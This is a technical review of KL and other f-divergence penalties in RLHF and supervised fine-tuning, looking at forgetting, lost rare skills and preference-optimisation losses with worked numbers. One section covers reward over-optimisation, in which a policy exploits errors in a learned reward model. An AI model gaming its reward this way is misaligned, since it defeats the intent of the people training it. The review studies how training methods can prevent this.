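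Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The supervised answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks were:

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
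|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training may have lowered some scores by changing how models respond to prompts. On a chat benchmark, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on Countdown. A drop to zero looks more like the model treating every prompt as an arithmetic puzzle than losing its knowledge.

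The KL penalty does not explain GRPO's advantage. Chen and colleagues removed it and got a similar trade-off everywhere except with Llama models trained on IFEval.

#### The two-peak simulation

Chen and colleagues used Gaussian curves to explain why the mode-seeking direction might cause less forgetting. The target has an old peak at −3.0, which represents prior knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, which represents the task to learn and holds the other 25%. They measured forgetting as the fall in the share of the old peak that the policy's curve overlaps, and learning as the rise in the share of the new peak that it overlaps.

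They started with a policy that was a single bell curve near the old peak. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, the policy had lost 0.64 of the old peak with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. This agrees with the standard account, though the difference is small.

They then gave the policy two bell curves, one at −3.5 with 75% of the probability and one at 0.5 with 25%. For the same gain, the forward KL lost 0.12 of the old peak, while the reverse KL left it largely intact. Under the reverse KL, training uses the policy's own samples. Samples from the old curve land where the target is already high, so they change the policy little, and training mostly moves the other curve to the new peak. Under the forward KL, training stretches the second curve to cover the new data and also takes probability from the old one.

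Several choices in the simulation favour this result. The forward-KL run saw samples only from the new peak, so nothing in its data would have made it keep the old one. That is realistic for fine-tuning on a new task, but it means the simulation tests the effect of the dataset's contents as much as the effect of the KL's direction. The forward-KL run that forgot also used a learning rate of 0.15, while the reverse-KL run used 0.01. At 0.01, the forward-KL run didn't reach the new peak. The reverse-KL run also began to forget when the researchers increased the distance the second curve had to travel, which was originally 3, to between 4 and 6.

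The picture also puts old and new knowledge into one output distribution. In a language model they usually belong to different prompts, and training on one affects the other through shared parameters. The picture would better fit several ways of solving the same problem, but then the mode at risk might hold 1% of the probability. The simulation does not cover a mode that small, since its old peak holds 75%.

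### Whose samples does training use?

Other experiments in both papers suggest that the source of the training data matters more than the direction of the KL. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that samples answers from the current policy and imitates the correct ones. Both preserved old skills, while supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, did not. Learning from incorrect answers therefore doesn't explain why the old skills were preserved.

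Training a policy to imitate its own correct answers is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, a policy-gradient step follows the gradient of a *forward* KL from the policy's current correct answers to the policy. The same update is reverse KL if we compare the policy with the fixed tilted distribution, and forward KL if we compare it with a target that moves with the policy. The algorithm is therefore "mode-seeking" only relative to a chosen target.

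Supervised fine-tuning can also cause very little forgetting. Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. This matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Fine-tuning on answers sampled only once, from the initial model, still caused severe forgetting.

In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. From all the labellings that were always correct, they calculated the one closest to the original network's own answers. Supervised training on those labels, which minimises the forward KL, preserved an older skill (recognising clothing) better than reinforcement learning did.

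#### Better settings narrow the gap

Part of the difference may come from how researchers tune supervised fine-tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reran the case in the table above where supervised fine-tuning forgot the most, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, one supervised setting scored 1.03 points lower than another on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on older ones. A developer who looked only at the new task would have picked the setting that forgot more.

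Chen and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate for fine-tuning on the model's own initial answers reduced forgetting, but the model could not reach the same performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues had also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. The newer result removes the most striking example of a gap between the two methods, but given this earlier work, it does not show that they always tie.

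Forgetting also depends on the teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model when both had supervised training on solutions from a larger Qwen model. On one science benchmark outside the training task, the Qwen student beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

#### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

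Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on KL(ref||pi), the forward KL, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods in the digit experiment, and 71% with language models. The reverse KL explained 93% in the digit experiment, so the result gives little support to one direction over the other. None of the reinforcement learning runs with language models penalised either divergence.

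Later evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, imitating its own initial answers produced a smaller divergence than imitating the larger model (39 against 48) but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a study of models' internal circuits, reports that reinforcement learning preserved more old skill than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger KL divergence in its outputs. KL divergence is a useful warning sign of forgetting but doesn't determine it by itself.

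### Three comparisons that share a name

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "forward" and "reverse" for comparisons with different targets:

| The policy compared with | Usual divergence | What the comparison does |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | KL(pi\|\|ref), reverse | Penalises change during RLHF |
| The tilted distribution | KL(pi\|\|pi\*), reverse | Measures how far RLHF is from its optimum |
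| A supervised dataset | KL(data\|\|pi), forward | Teaches the model to imitate given answers |

Training with a forward KL pushes a model to cover whatever the target contains. The reference model's rare answers are covered if the reference is the target, but a dataset of chemistry solutions by another model contains neither coding examples nor the original model's unusual ways of doing chemistry. Forgetting under supervised fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a forward-KL penalty towards the reference would fail. Reinforcement learning's good record of preserving performance on old tasks also doesn't show that a reverse-KL penalty protects rare answers, especially since much of that record comes from runs without a penalty.

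#### Old skills on other tasks

Training on the model's own current answers tends to preserve skills on other tasks, at least with commonly used settings. The evidence does not support crediting the reverse KL for this, although Lambert attributes the advantage to mode-seeking. Supervised methods that minimise a forward KL can also retain old skills when their data stay close to the model or their updates are small. The KL penalty is also not necessary for retaining those skills.

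#### Rare answers on trained prompts

The forgetting experiments mostly score one answer per question on *other* tasks, so they reveal little about a method that the model used once in a hundred attempts on its training prompts. But Shenfeld and colleagues give a theorem that seems relevant. Under this theorem, policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original model, among those the model can represent. If the model could represent any policy, the result would be the filtered model, which keeps all correct answers in their original proportions.

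The theorem assumes that each update completely fits the policy's current correct answers, while real training takes small gradient steps. It also assumes a family of policies with a special geometry that neural networks generally lack, as the researchers acknowledge. In the exact-gradient calculation for the combinatorics problem, KL(ref||pi) was 2.58 nats when accuracy reached 99%, compared with 2.56 for an equally accurate policy that kept the original proportions. A policy can therefore change almost as little as possible and still use a rare method fourteen times less often.

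*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the loss to two biases towards already common answers. The first is that a correct answer's probability rises in proportion to its probability under the base model. This alone leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged. The second is an additional boost for common answers, which would make rare methods relatively rarer.

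Sampling from the policy keeps updates close to what the model already does, which helps protect unrelated abilities. But the policy rarely samples an unusual correct answer, so training rarely reinforces it. The reverse KL penalizes losing that answer only slightly, which explains why the penalty fails to prevent the loss, but not what causes it.

### What if training never reaches the optimum?

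Defenders of the standard account can reply that two divergences with the same ideal solution may still lead to different policies, because real models have limits and real training stops early. Kruszewski and colleagues make this argument and give it the strongest support so far. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They kept the filtered model as the target and varied only the divergence, within a family that runs from reverse to forward KL.

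Training close to the reverse KL made many medium-difficulty problems easy but left many hard ones unsolved after 256 attempts. Training nearer the forward KL gave the best coverage at 256 attempts but a smaller gain in single-attempt accuracy. Both used the same target, so the target cannot explain the difference. The choice of divergence therefore matters in practice, even if it would not matter for a perfectly flexible policy trained to convergence.

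The same experiment also shows that hard problems can be preserved without changing the direction of the KL. GRPO with a strong *reverse*-KL penalty (a beta of 0.1) made almost no hard problems unsolvable, much like the run nearer the forward KL, although its overall coverage was lower.

The researchers do not know whether the model's limits or the training path caused the difference between divergences. They suggest testing this by starting training near the forward KL and moving gradually towards the reverse. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near the reverse KL from the start, the path would matter. If not, the model's limits would be the better explanation.

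For large language models, the path that training takes seems a more likely cause than the direction of the KL, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference and few runs last long enough for the reverse KL to restore a mode that has nearly vanished.

This reply supports only part of the standard account, the claim that the route to a fixed target matters. A forward-KL penalty added to the reward, however, does not follow the forward-KL route to the tilted distribution. In the Lean experiment, even the runs nearer the forward KL learned from the current policy's samples, with a cap on the extra weight given to rare correct proofs. They could slow the decline of a rare proof while it still appeared in the samples, but could not directly bring it back once it had stopped appearing.

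## What would other divergences charge and keep?

Reverse and forward KL are both f-divergences, and researchers have proposed several other f-divergences as penalties for RLHF. A single function defines each f-divergence and determines how large the penalty is for losing a rare skill and how much of that skill the best policy keeps.

### The generator

Let u be the ratio pi(y|x)/ref(y|x), so that u = 1 means no change and u = 0 means the policy never gives the response. An f-divergence averages a function of this ratio over the reference model's responses:

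D_f(pi, ref) = E_ref[f(u)]

The function f, called the generator, must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0. Convexity guarantees that the divergence is never negative. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, because weighting responses by ref · u is the same as weighting them by pi. Setting f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL.

Two adjustments make generators comparable. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because u averages to 1 over the reference model's responses, so we can choose f'(1) = 0. (The same adjustment, applied to samples from the policy, produces the k3 estimator.) Multiplying f by a constant has the same effect as multiplying beta by it, so we can also set f''(1) = 1. For a small change from the reference model, every divergence is then about half the average of (u − 1)², so a given beta penalizes small changes about equally under all of them.

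*APO* (Wang, 2025), which trains a policy towards a target distribution with an alpha-divergence, notes that every alpha-divergence behaves like a KL near the target. Alpha therefore matters mainly when the policy is far away. A mode that has almost vanished is far away in this sense, even if the total divergence is tiny.

### The price of deletion under any generator

Suppose the policy deletes a mode with share p and scales up everything else by 1/(1 − p). The divergence is

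p · f(0) + (1 − p) · f(1/(1 − p))

After the two adjustments, the second term is only about p²/2. The price of deletion is therefore about p · f(0). For the reverse KL, the adjusted generator is u log u − u + 1, so f(0) = 1 and the price is p, as before. (The unadjusted generator has f(0) = 0 and charges for the growth of the other responses instead, but the total is the same.)

| Penalty | Adjusted generator | f(0) | Price of cutting a 1% skill to one in a million | f(10) |
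|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 40.5 |
| Reverse KL | u log u − u + 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 14.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2u log u − 2(u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 1.39 | 0.0139 | 8.5 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√u − 1)² | 2 | 0.0197 | 9.4 |
| Forward KL | u − 1 − log u | infinite | 0.0822 | 6.7 |

The alpha-divergences have f(0) = 1/(1 − alpha). Setting alpha = 0.5 gives the squared Hellinger distance, and extending the formula to alpha = −1 gives chi-squared. Penalizing deletion ten times as heavily as the reverse KL does would require alpha = 0.9.

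Replacing reverse KL with Jensen–Shannon raises the penalty for deleting a skill sampled 1% of the time from 0.010 to 0.014, an increase that would be too small to notice in a training log.

The last column shows the penalty for making a response ten times as common, per unit of its reference probability. Chi-squared penalizes making a response more common the most and removing it the least, while forward KL does the reverse. A developer who fears that the policy will exploit an unreliable reward model has reason to prefer the divergences at the top of the table, and one who fears losing rare skills has reason to prefer those at the bottom.

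The generator f also determines how strongly the penalty pulls up a mode that has already shrunk. When the mode's share has fallen from p to a much smaller q, the upward pull on its logit is about −q · f'(q/p), before multiplying by beta. For a mode that has fallen from 1% to one in a million, this is 0.000001 under chi-squared, 0.000017 under Jensen–Shannon, 0.0002 under squared Hellinger and 0.01 under forward KL. The first three pulls fade to zero as the mode disappears, as reverse KL's does.

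### The optimal policy for a general f

For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ pi(y) · r(y) − beta · Σ ref(y) · f(pi(y)/ref(y))

The probabilities must add up to one and cannot be negative. Lagrange multipliers handle both constraints: a number lambda for the sum, and a number a(y) ≥ 0 for each response. At the optimum,

r(y) − beta · f'(pi\*(y)/ref(y)) − lambda + a(y) = 0

and a(y) can be positive only if pi\*(y) is zero. For every response that the policy still gives, a(y) therefore drops out, and

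pi\*(y) = ref(y) · (f')⁻¹[(r(y) − lambda)/beta]

where (f')⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative. The value of lambda is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the response, and usually has to be found numerically.

Write s = lambda − r(y) for how far a response's reward falls below lambda. The optimal ratio pi\*/ref is then:

| Penalty | Optimal pi\*/ref | When s is large |
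|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(−s/beta) | Exponential decline |
| Alpha-divergence | [1 + alpha · s/beta]^(−1/alpha) | Power law |
| Forward KL | 1/(1 + s/beta) | Inversely proportional to s |
| Jensen–Shannon | w/(2 − w), with w = exp(−s/(2 · beta)) | Exponential, at half the rate |
| Chi-squared | 1 − s/beta, or 0 if that is negative | Zero |

Reverse KL gives the tilted distribution again, with lambda equal to beta · log Z. For the forward KL, writing Lambda for lambda + beta gives

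pi\*(y) = beta · ref(y)/(Lambda − r(y))

which is the form that GX-Chen and colleagues derive. Lambda must be larger than the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative or infinite.

When a response's reward is far below lambda, doubling the shortfall halves the response's probability under forward KL and quarters it at alpha = 0.5. Under reverse KL, the same doubling squares the ratio of the response's probability to its reference probability, so a ratio of one in a thousand becomes one in a million. Jensen–Shannon also has an exponential tail, and for low-reward responses it acts much like reverse KL with twice the beta.

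A chi-squared penalty removes low-reward responses altogether. A 1% mode disappears from the optimum once its reward is 1.01 · beta below that of everything else. With reverse KL, the same shortfall still leaves it at about 0.37%.

The ratio pi\*/ref for a response depends only on its reward. Equally rewarded answers therefore keep their reference proportions under all of these divergences, as they do under the two KLs, and the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe also persists.

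### A worked comparison

Suppose the reference model uses a rare method 1% of the time and a common one 99% of the time. The rare method scores 0, the common one 1, and beta is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the rare method's odds fall from 1 in 99 by a factor of e^10, which leaves a share of

(0.01/0.99) · e^(−10) = 4.6 × 10^−7

Under forward KL, the two shares are 0.099/(Lambda − 1) and 0.001/Lambda. They sum to one when Lambda = 1.0991, so the rare method keeps a share of 9.1 × 10^−4.

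The result for Jensen–Shannon depends on how the generator f is scaled. Wang and colleagues use a version with f''(1) = 0.5, which resists small changes half as strongly as reverse KL at the same beta. In that version, f' is log[2u/(1 + u)], so a reward gap of 1 divides 2u/(1 + u) by e^10. Doubling f to match reverse KL's curvature also doubles f', and the same gap then divides 2u/(1 + u) by only e^5.

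The table adds a case in which the rare method scores only 0.2 less than the common one. The last column covers the earlier combinatorics problem, where 31% of the reference model's answers are correct and 69% are wrong.

| Penalty, beta = 0.1 | 1% mode scoring 0.2 less | 1% mode scoring 1 less | Wrong answers left on the combinatorics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, Wang and colleagues' scale | 0.07% | 2.3 × 10^−7 | 0.002% |
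| Reverse KL | 0.14% | 4.6 × 10^−7 | 0.01% |
| Jensen–Shannon, matched curvature | 0.23% | 3.4 × 10^−5 | 0.36% |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.8 × 10^−4 | 2.2% |
| Forward KL | 0.33% | 9.1 × 10^−4 | 6.7% |

When the rare method scores only slightly lower, the choice of divergence matters little. Every penalty except chi-squared keeps it at between one in 300 and one in 1,400 samples. With the larger score gap, the range is one in 1,100 to one in 4.4 million.

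On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, Jensen–Shannon keeps less of a low-reward mode than reverse KL does, although it is often presented as a compromise between the two KLs because it treats the policy and the reference symmetrically. Matching the curvature moves it between the two KLs, but its tail is exponential, so it keeps less and less relative to forward KL as beta shrinks. If beta is 0.01 and the gap is 1, forward KL keeps the rare method at 10^−4, while Jensen–Shannon keeps it at about 10^−24 even with matched curvature. An alpha-divergence with alpha = 0.5 keeps it at 4 × 10^−6, which makes it a more genuine compromise.

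The last column shows the downside of this protection. A penalty responds only to the reward, so it cannot distinguish a useful method that the reward model underrates from a wrong answer.

In this example, a developer could also protect the rare method by strengthening the reverse KL, but more answers would be wrong than under forward KL. To keep the zero-scoring method at 9.1 × 10^−4, the developer would have to raise beta from 0.1 to about 0.42, and the error rate on the combinatorics problem would then be 16.7%, compared with 6.7% under forward KL. Changing the divergence therefore does more than rescale beta.

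All these figures describe exact optima, which real training may never reach.

### From a penalty to a preference loss

The same derivation leads to f-DPO, the version of direct preference optimisation that Wang and colleagues built for other divergences. Like DPO, it writes the reward in terms of the policy. Solving the optimality condition for the reward gives

r(y) = beta · f'(pi\*(y)/ref(y)) + lambda − a(y)

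The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Lambda is the same for both, so it cancels. The terms a(y_w) and a(y_l) can differ, and they cannot be determined from the policy's probabilities.

They vanish if f' falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. In that case, the first sliver of probability given to a missing response reduces the penalty at an infinite rate, so the optimal policy never leaves any response at zero. Every a(y) is then zero, and the reward gap is a function of the policy alone. Replacing the optimal policy with the one in training gives the loss for each pair:

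−log sigma[beta · f'(u_w) − beta · f'(u_l)]

Here sigma is the logistic function, u_w is the ratio pi/ref for the preferred response, and u_l is the same ratio for the rejected one. The divergence enters only through f':

| Divergence | f'(u), leaving out constants that cancel |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | log u |
| Forward KL | −1/u |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[2u/(1 + u)] |
| Alpha-divergence | −u^(−alpha)/alpha |

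Chi-squared fails the condition because its derivative is finite at zero. Every response whose reward falls below the cut-off gets probability zero, so the policy can't be used to tell which of two such responses has the higher reward. Total variation, which averages |u − 1|/2, also fails because its derivative takes only two values and therefore has no inverse.

The constant must be additive. Wang and colleagues first tried to normalise by dividing by a factor Z, as one does for the tilted distribution. That puts Z inside f', where only a logarithm would turn it into a separate term that cancels.

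#### What the losses ask of a rejected answer

Suppose raters prefer one response to another by 4 to 1, which is a reward gap of 1.39, and beta is 0.1. Fitting those odds exactly requires a difference in f' of 13.9 between the two responses.

Ordinary DPO can reach this reward margin through any changes that multiply the ratio of preferred to rejected probability by about a million, such as making the preferred response a thousand times as probable and the rejected one a thousandth as probable. Under the forward KL, cutting the rejected response to a fifteenth of its reference probability is enough, even if the preferred response's probability does not change.

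Jensen–Shannon f-DPO fits the raters' odds almost entirely by making the rejected response less probable. However common the preferred response becomes, 2u/(1 + u) stays below 2, so that response contributes less than a factor of two, and the rejected response must become more than a million times less probable to make up the rest. If training ran long enough to fit the raters' odds, a competent but unfashionable method that loses most of its comparisons would therefore become rarer under Jensen–Shannon f-DPO than under forward-KL f-DPO.

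### Why chi-PO penalises growth

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, found a way to use chi-squared in preference optimisation despite its cut-off. Their method, chi-PO, adds a KL term:

f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 + u log u

Up to a constant, the derivative is now u + log u, which falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. The method replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u and clips extreme differences. The KL term is needed only for the derivation, and the main guarantee holds equally well with any smaller positive weight on that term.

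The method is designed to prevent reward over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward, especially on responses that the comparison data rarely cover. Huang and colleagues measure this risk with a coverage coefficient, E_pi[pi/ref], which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. It indicates how far a reward model trained on the reference model's responses can be trusted on the policy's.

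The reverse KL stays small for some dangerous changes. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 10%, the reverse KL is only about 1.1 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000. Penalising chi-squared keeps the policy near responses where the reward is reliable.

This changes how much data the method needs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard guarantee for DPO, in which the error grows with the coverage coefficient of the worst policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for chi-PO that depends instead on the coefficient of whichever policy one wants to match. If the data cover a good policy well, chi-PO will do nearly as well as that policy given enough comparisons, even when the data cover other policies poorly.

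The guarantee does nothing for rare skills. With rewards between 0 and R, the limits on the optimal ratio pi\*/ref are, up to constant factors:

| Penalty | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(−R/beta) | exp(R/beta) |
| Mixed chi-squared | exp(−R/beta) | 1 + R/beta |

The lower limits are the same. The researchers note that their lower limit comes from the KL term, which their analysis needs only for the DPO-style derivation. In the worked example, mixed chi-squared would leave the zero-scoring method with a share of 1.3 × 10^−6, about three times its share under reverse KL. That small advantage depends on scale, because the mixed generator has a curvature of 2. With the curvature matched to reverse KL, the share drops to 6 × 10^−11.

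With R = 1 and beta = 0.1, mixed chi-squared lets a response become at most 11 times as common, while reverse KL allows a factor of about 22,000. The 11-fold limit prevents one kind of collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a single wording that was originally very improbable.

The mixed chi-squared penalty also limits how much useful rare skills can grow. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to a problem are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy is correct 99.6% of the time under reverse KL, 90% under forward KL and 8.7% under mixed chi-squared. A developer could lower beta to let these skills grow more, but that would also weaken the protection against over-optimisation.

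Protecting against lost skills does not by itself prevent over-optimisation either. Some earlier methods added an imitation term to DPO, which trains the policy on responses from the reference model. This term equals a forward-KL penalty up to a constant. Huang and colleagues show that the combination can fail to achieve their kind of guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, a condition that language models do not meet.

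### How efficiently can a policy learn?

Researchers also compare divergences by how much data a policy needs to get close to its optimum. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyzes learning from a fixed dataset sampled from the reference model. The number of samples needed to come within epsilon of the best objective value grows in proportion to 1/epsilon. Under reverse KL, it must also grow with the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference model's. An optimal policy that makes some response a thousand times as common can therefore need far more data than one that stays close to the reference.

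The dependence on coverage disappears if f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. Chi-squared meets this condition, but the reverse KL does not, because its curvature is 1/u, which shrinks towards zero as a response becomes more common. Simulations with simple decision problems and an experiment on handwritten digits were consistent with the theory.

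Zhao and colleagues explain that the stronger penalty keeps both the optimal policy and the learned one close to the reference. Chi-squared's advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because they measure success against each divergence's own objective. The chi-squared target is easier to reach, since it requires little change from the reference where data are scarce.

#### Learning while collecting preferences

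In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study online RLHF, where the learner chooses pairs of responses, receives a preference for each pair and updates its policy. Their theory covers divergences that satisfy the f-DPO condition, including forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. They analyse two ways of choosing responses.

One method adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses. Its *regret*, the total shortfall from the optimum over T rounds, grows only as log T. The bonus takes a lot of compute to calculate, so the other method uses the slope of (f')⁻¹ instead. It samples responses more often where this function is steep, because a small error in the reward there causes a large error in the policy. After T rounds, its remaining shortfall is of order 1/T.

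These rates hold for every divergence covered, but the constants differ. In the regret bound, the constant is the largest value of 1/[u · f''(u)], or equivalently of the slope of (f')⁻¹ divided by its value. For reverse KL it is 1. For forward KL it is the largest u, the factor by which the probability of the most favoured response has grown. That factor is about 90 in the example where 1% of answers are correct and beta is 0.1. The forward KL bound is therefore loosest when training has to make a rare correct answer common, though a loose upper bound does not prove that learning is slow.

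A mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL has a constant below 1, and so does u log u − log u, the sum of reverse and forward KL. In simulations with ten possible responses and a linear reward, both had smaller shortfalls than reverse KL alone.

Differences in scale again explain part of this. At the same beta, the chi-squared mixture in this paper has three times the curvature of reverse KL near the reference, and the sum of the two KLs has twice the curvature. If the curvatures were matched, their constants could be as high as 3 and 2. Each shortfall is also measured on a different objective, so a smaller shortfall does not mean a better model.

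Like forward KL, the sum of forward and reverse KL has an infinite penalty for deletion and a slowly declining tail, but its constant cannot grow without limit as forward KL's can. In the worked example with matched curvature, it keeps the zero-scoring method at a share of 5.5 × 10^−4, about 60% of its share under forward KL and 1,200 times its share under reverse KL.

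## What happened when they were tried in preference optimisation?

Researchers have tested alternative divergences mostly on chat and summarisation data, and have usually scored the results by a judge's preferences and the variety of the text. Some methods use the divergence to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model, while others use it to measure the policy's distance from a target distribution that already includes the reward.

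### f-DPO on helpfulness data

Wang and colleagues published the first broad comparison of penalties in 2023. They used f-DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset, which pairs chatbot answers that people preferred with ones they rejected. They then sampled 25 answers to each test prompt.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
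| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer, so guessing would score 50%. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the answers share, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

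The accuracy figures are rough, which makes the table's apparent smooth trade of accuracy for variety less certain. All six are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, Jensen–Shannon ranked one pair fewer correctly than reverse KL, and forward KL's score is within sampling error of guessing. Some of the variety under forward KL may be there because the policy learned little from the preferences. The table also has only one row per divergence, so it cannot show whether reverse KL with a larger beta would have made the same trade.

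Changing the sampling temperature affected the variety of wording more than changing the divergence did. Increasing the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 raised the reverse-KL model's distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, while switching to forward KL at a temperature of 1.0 raised it only to 0.210. At 1.4, the Jensen–Shannon model's answers were slightly less varied than the reverse-KL model's by both self-BLEU and distinct-2.

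On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged the Jensen–Shannon model's answers better than the reverse-KL model's. The alpha-divergences ranked below Jensen–Shannon, and forward KL ranked last.

### Why Jensen–Shannon stays close to reverse KL

On the entropy scale, Jensen–Shannon is only 8% of the way from reverse to forward KL. This is because the f-DPO loss depends on the difference in f'(u) between the preferred and the rejected answer, where u is pi/ref. When u is small, Jensen–Shannon's f'(u), log[2u/(1 + u)], is almost exactly reverse KL's log u plus log 2. The log 2 cancels in the difference, so the two losses are nearly the same.

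If training has cut the preferred answer to a hundredth of its reference probability and the rejected one to a ten-thousandth, the difference is 4.61 under reverse KL and 4.60 under Jensen–Shannon. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, so the two losses are nearly identical for much of training. They differ mainly for answers that have become more probable than they were under the reference model.

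For forward KL, f'(u) is −1/u, and the same pair gives a difference of 9,900. At a beta of 0.1, the loss for this pair is essentially zero, so the pair stops influencing training. If the policy had the two answers in the wrong order, the pair would produce an enormous update. For answers that have become much more probable, −1/u is almost flat, so the loss does little to raise a preferred answer's probability further. These properties may explain the low accuracy.

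### Forward KL inside PPO's reward

Wang and colleagues also tried the divergences in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward of each sample, and it trains a second network, the value function, to predict the result. With t for the inverse ratio ref/pi, the penalties per sample are:

Reverse KL: −log t

Jensen–Shannon: t log t − (t + 1) log[(t + 1)/2]

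Forward KL: t log t

When a response's probability has fallen from 1% to one in a million, the ratio t is 10,000. Reverse KL then adds 9.2 · beta to the response's reward, Jensen–Shannon subtracts about 6,900 · beta, and forward KL subtracts about 92,000 · beta. Ratios for single tokens are usually less extreme, but Wang and colleagues still found that the forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties fluctuated too much for the value function to learn accurate predictions.

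Besides the size of the numbers, another problem is that both penalties *reduce* the reward of a response that has become too rare, as the k3 estimator also does. Wang and colleagues improved PPO's results for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences by moving the penalty from the reward to the loss. In an experiment on film reviews, f-DPO still achieved more reward for a given divergence than either version of PPO.

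### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Wang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can increase the expected calibration error by at most 2 · √(2 · KL), and they prove a similar limit for Jensen–Shannon divergence. Since this error cannot exceed 1, the KL limit is informative only when the KL divergence is below 0.125 nats. Even choosing the better of two samples gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats.

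Their experiment, which treated each HH pair as a binary prediction, was more useful. Calibration error grew during training, and a larger beta limited the growth under every divergence. This result concerns confidence in ranking common answers and provides little evidence about rare skills, whose loss barely changes the KL.

### Choosing the target separately

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, keep the choice of target separate from the choice of divergence. Their method, f-DPG, first defines a target distribution p and then trains the policy to approach it under any f-divergence. They use three kinds of target:

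- For a yes-or-no requirement, such as code that compiles, p is the original model restricted to outputs that meet it (the filtered model).
- For a numerical reward, p is the tilted distribution.
- For a requirement on the whole output, such as mentioning men and women equally often, p reweights the original model until the averages match.

Changing the divergence changes the optimal policy in f-DPO, but in f-DPG it changes only how the policy approaches a fixed target and how close the policy gets.

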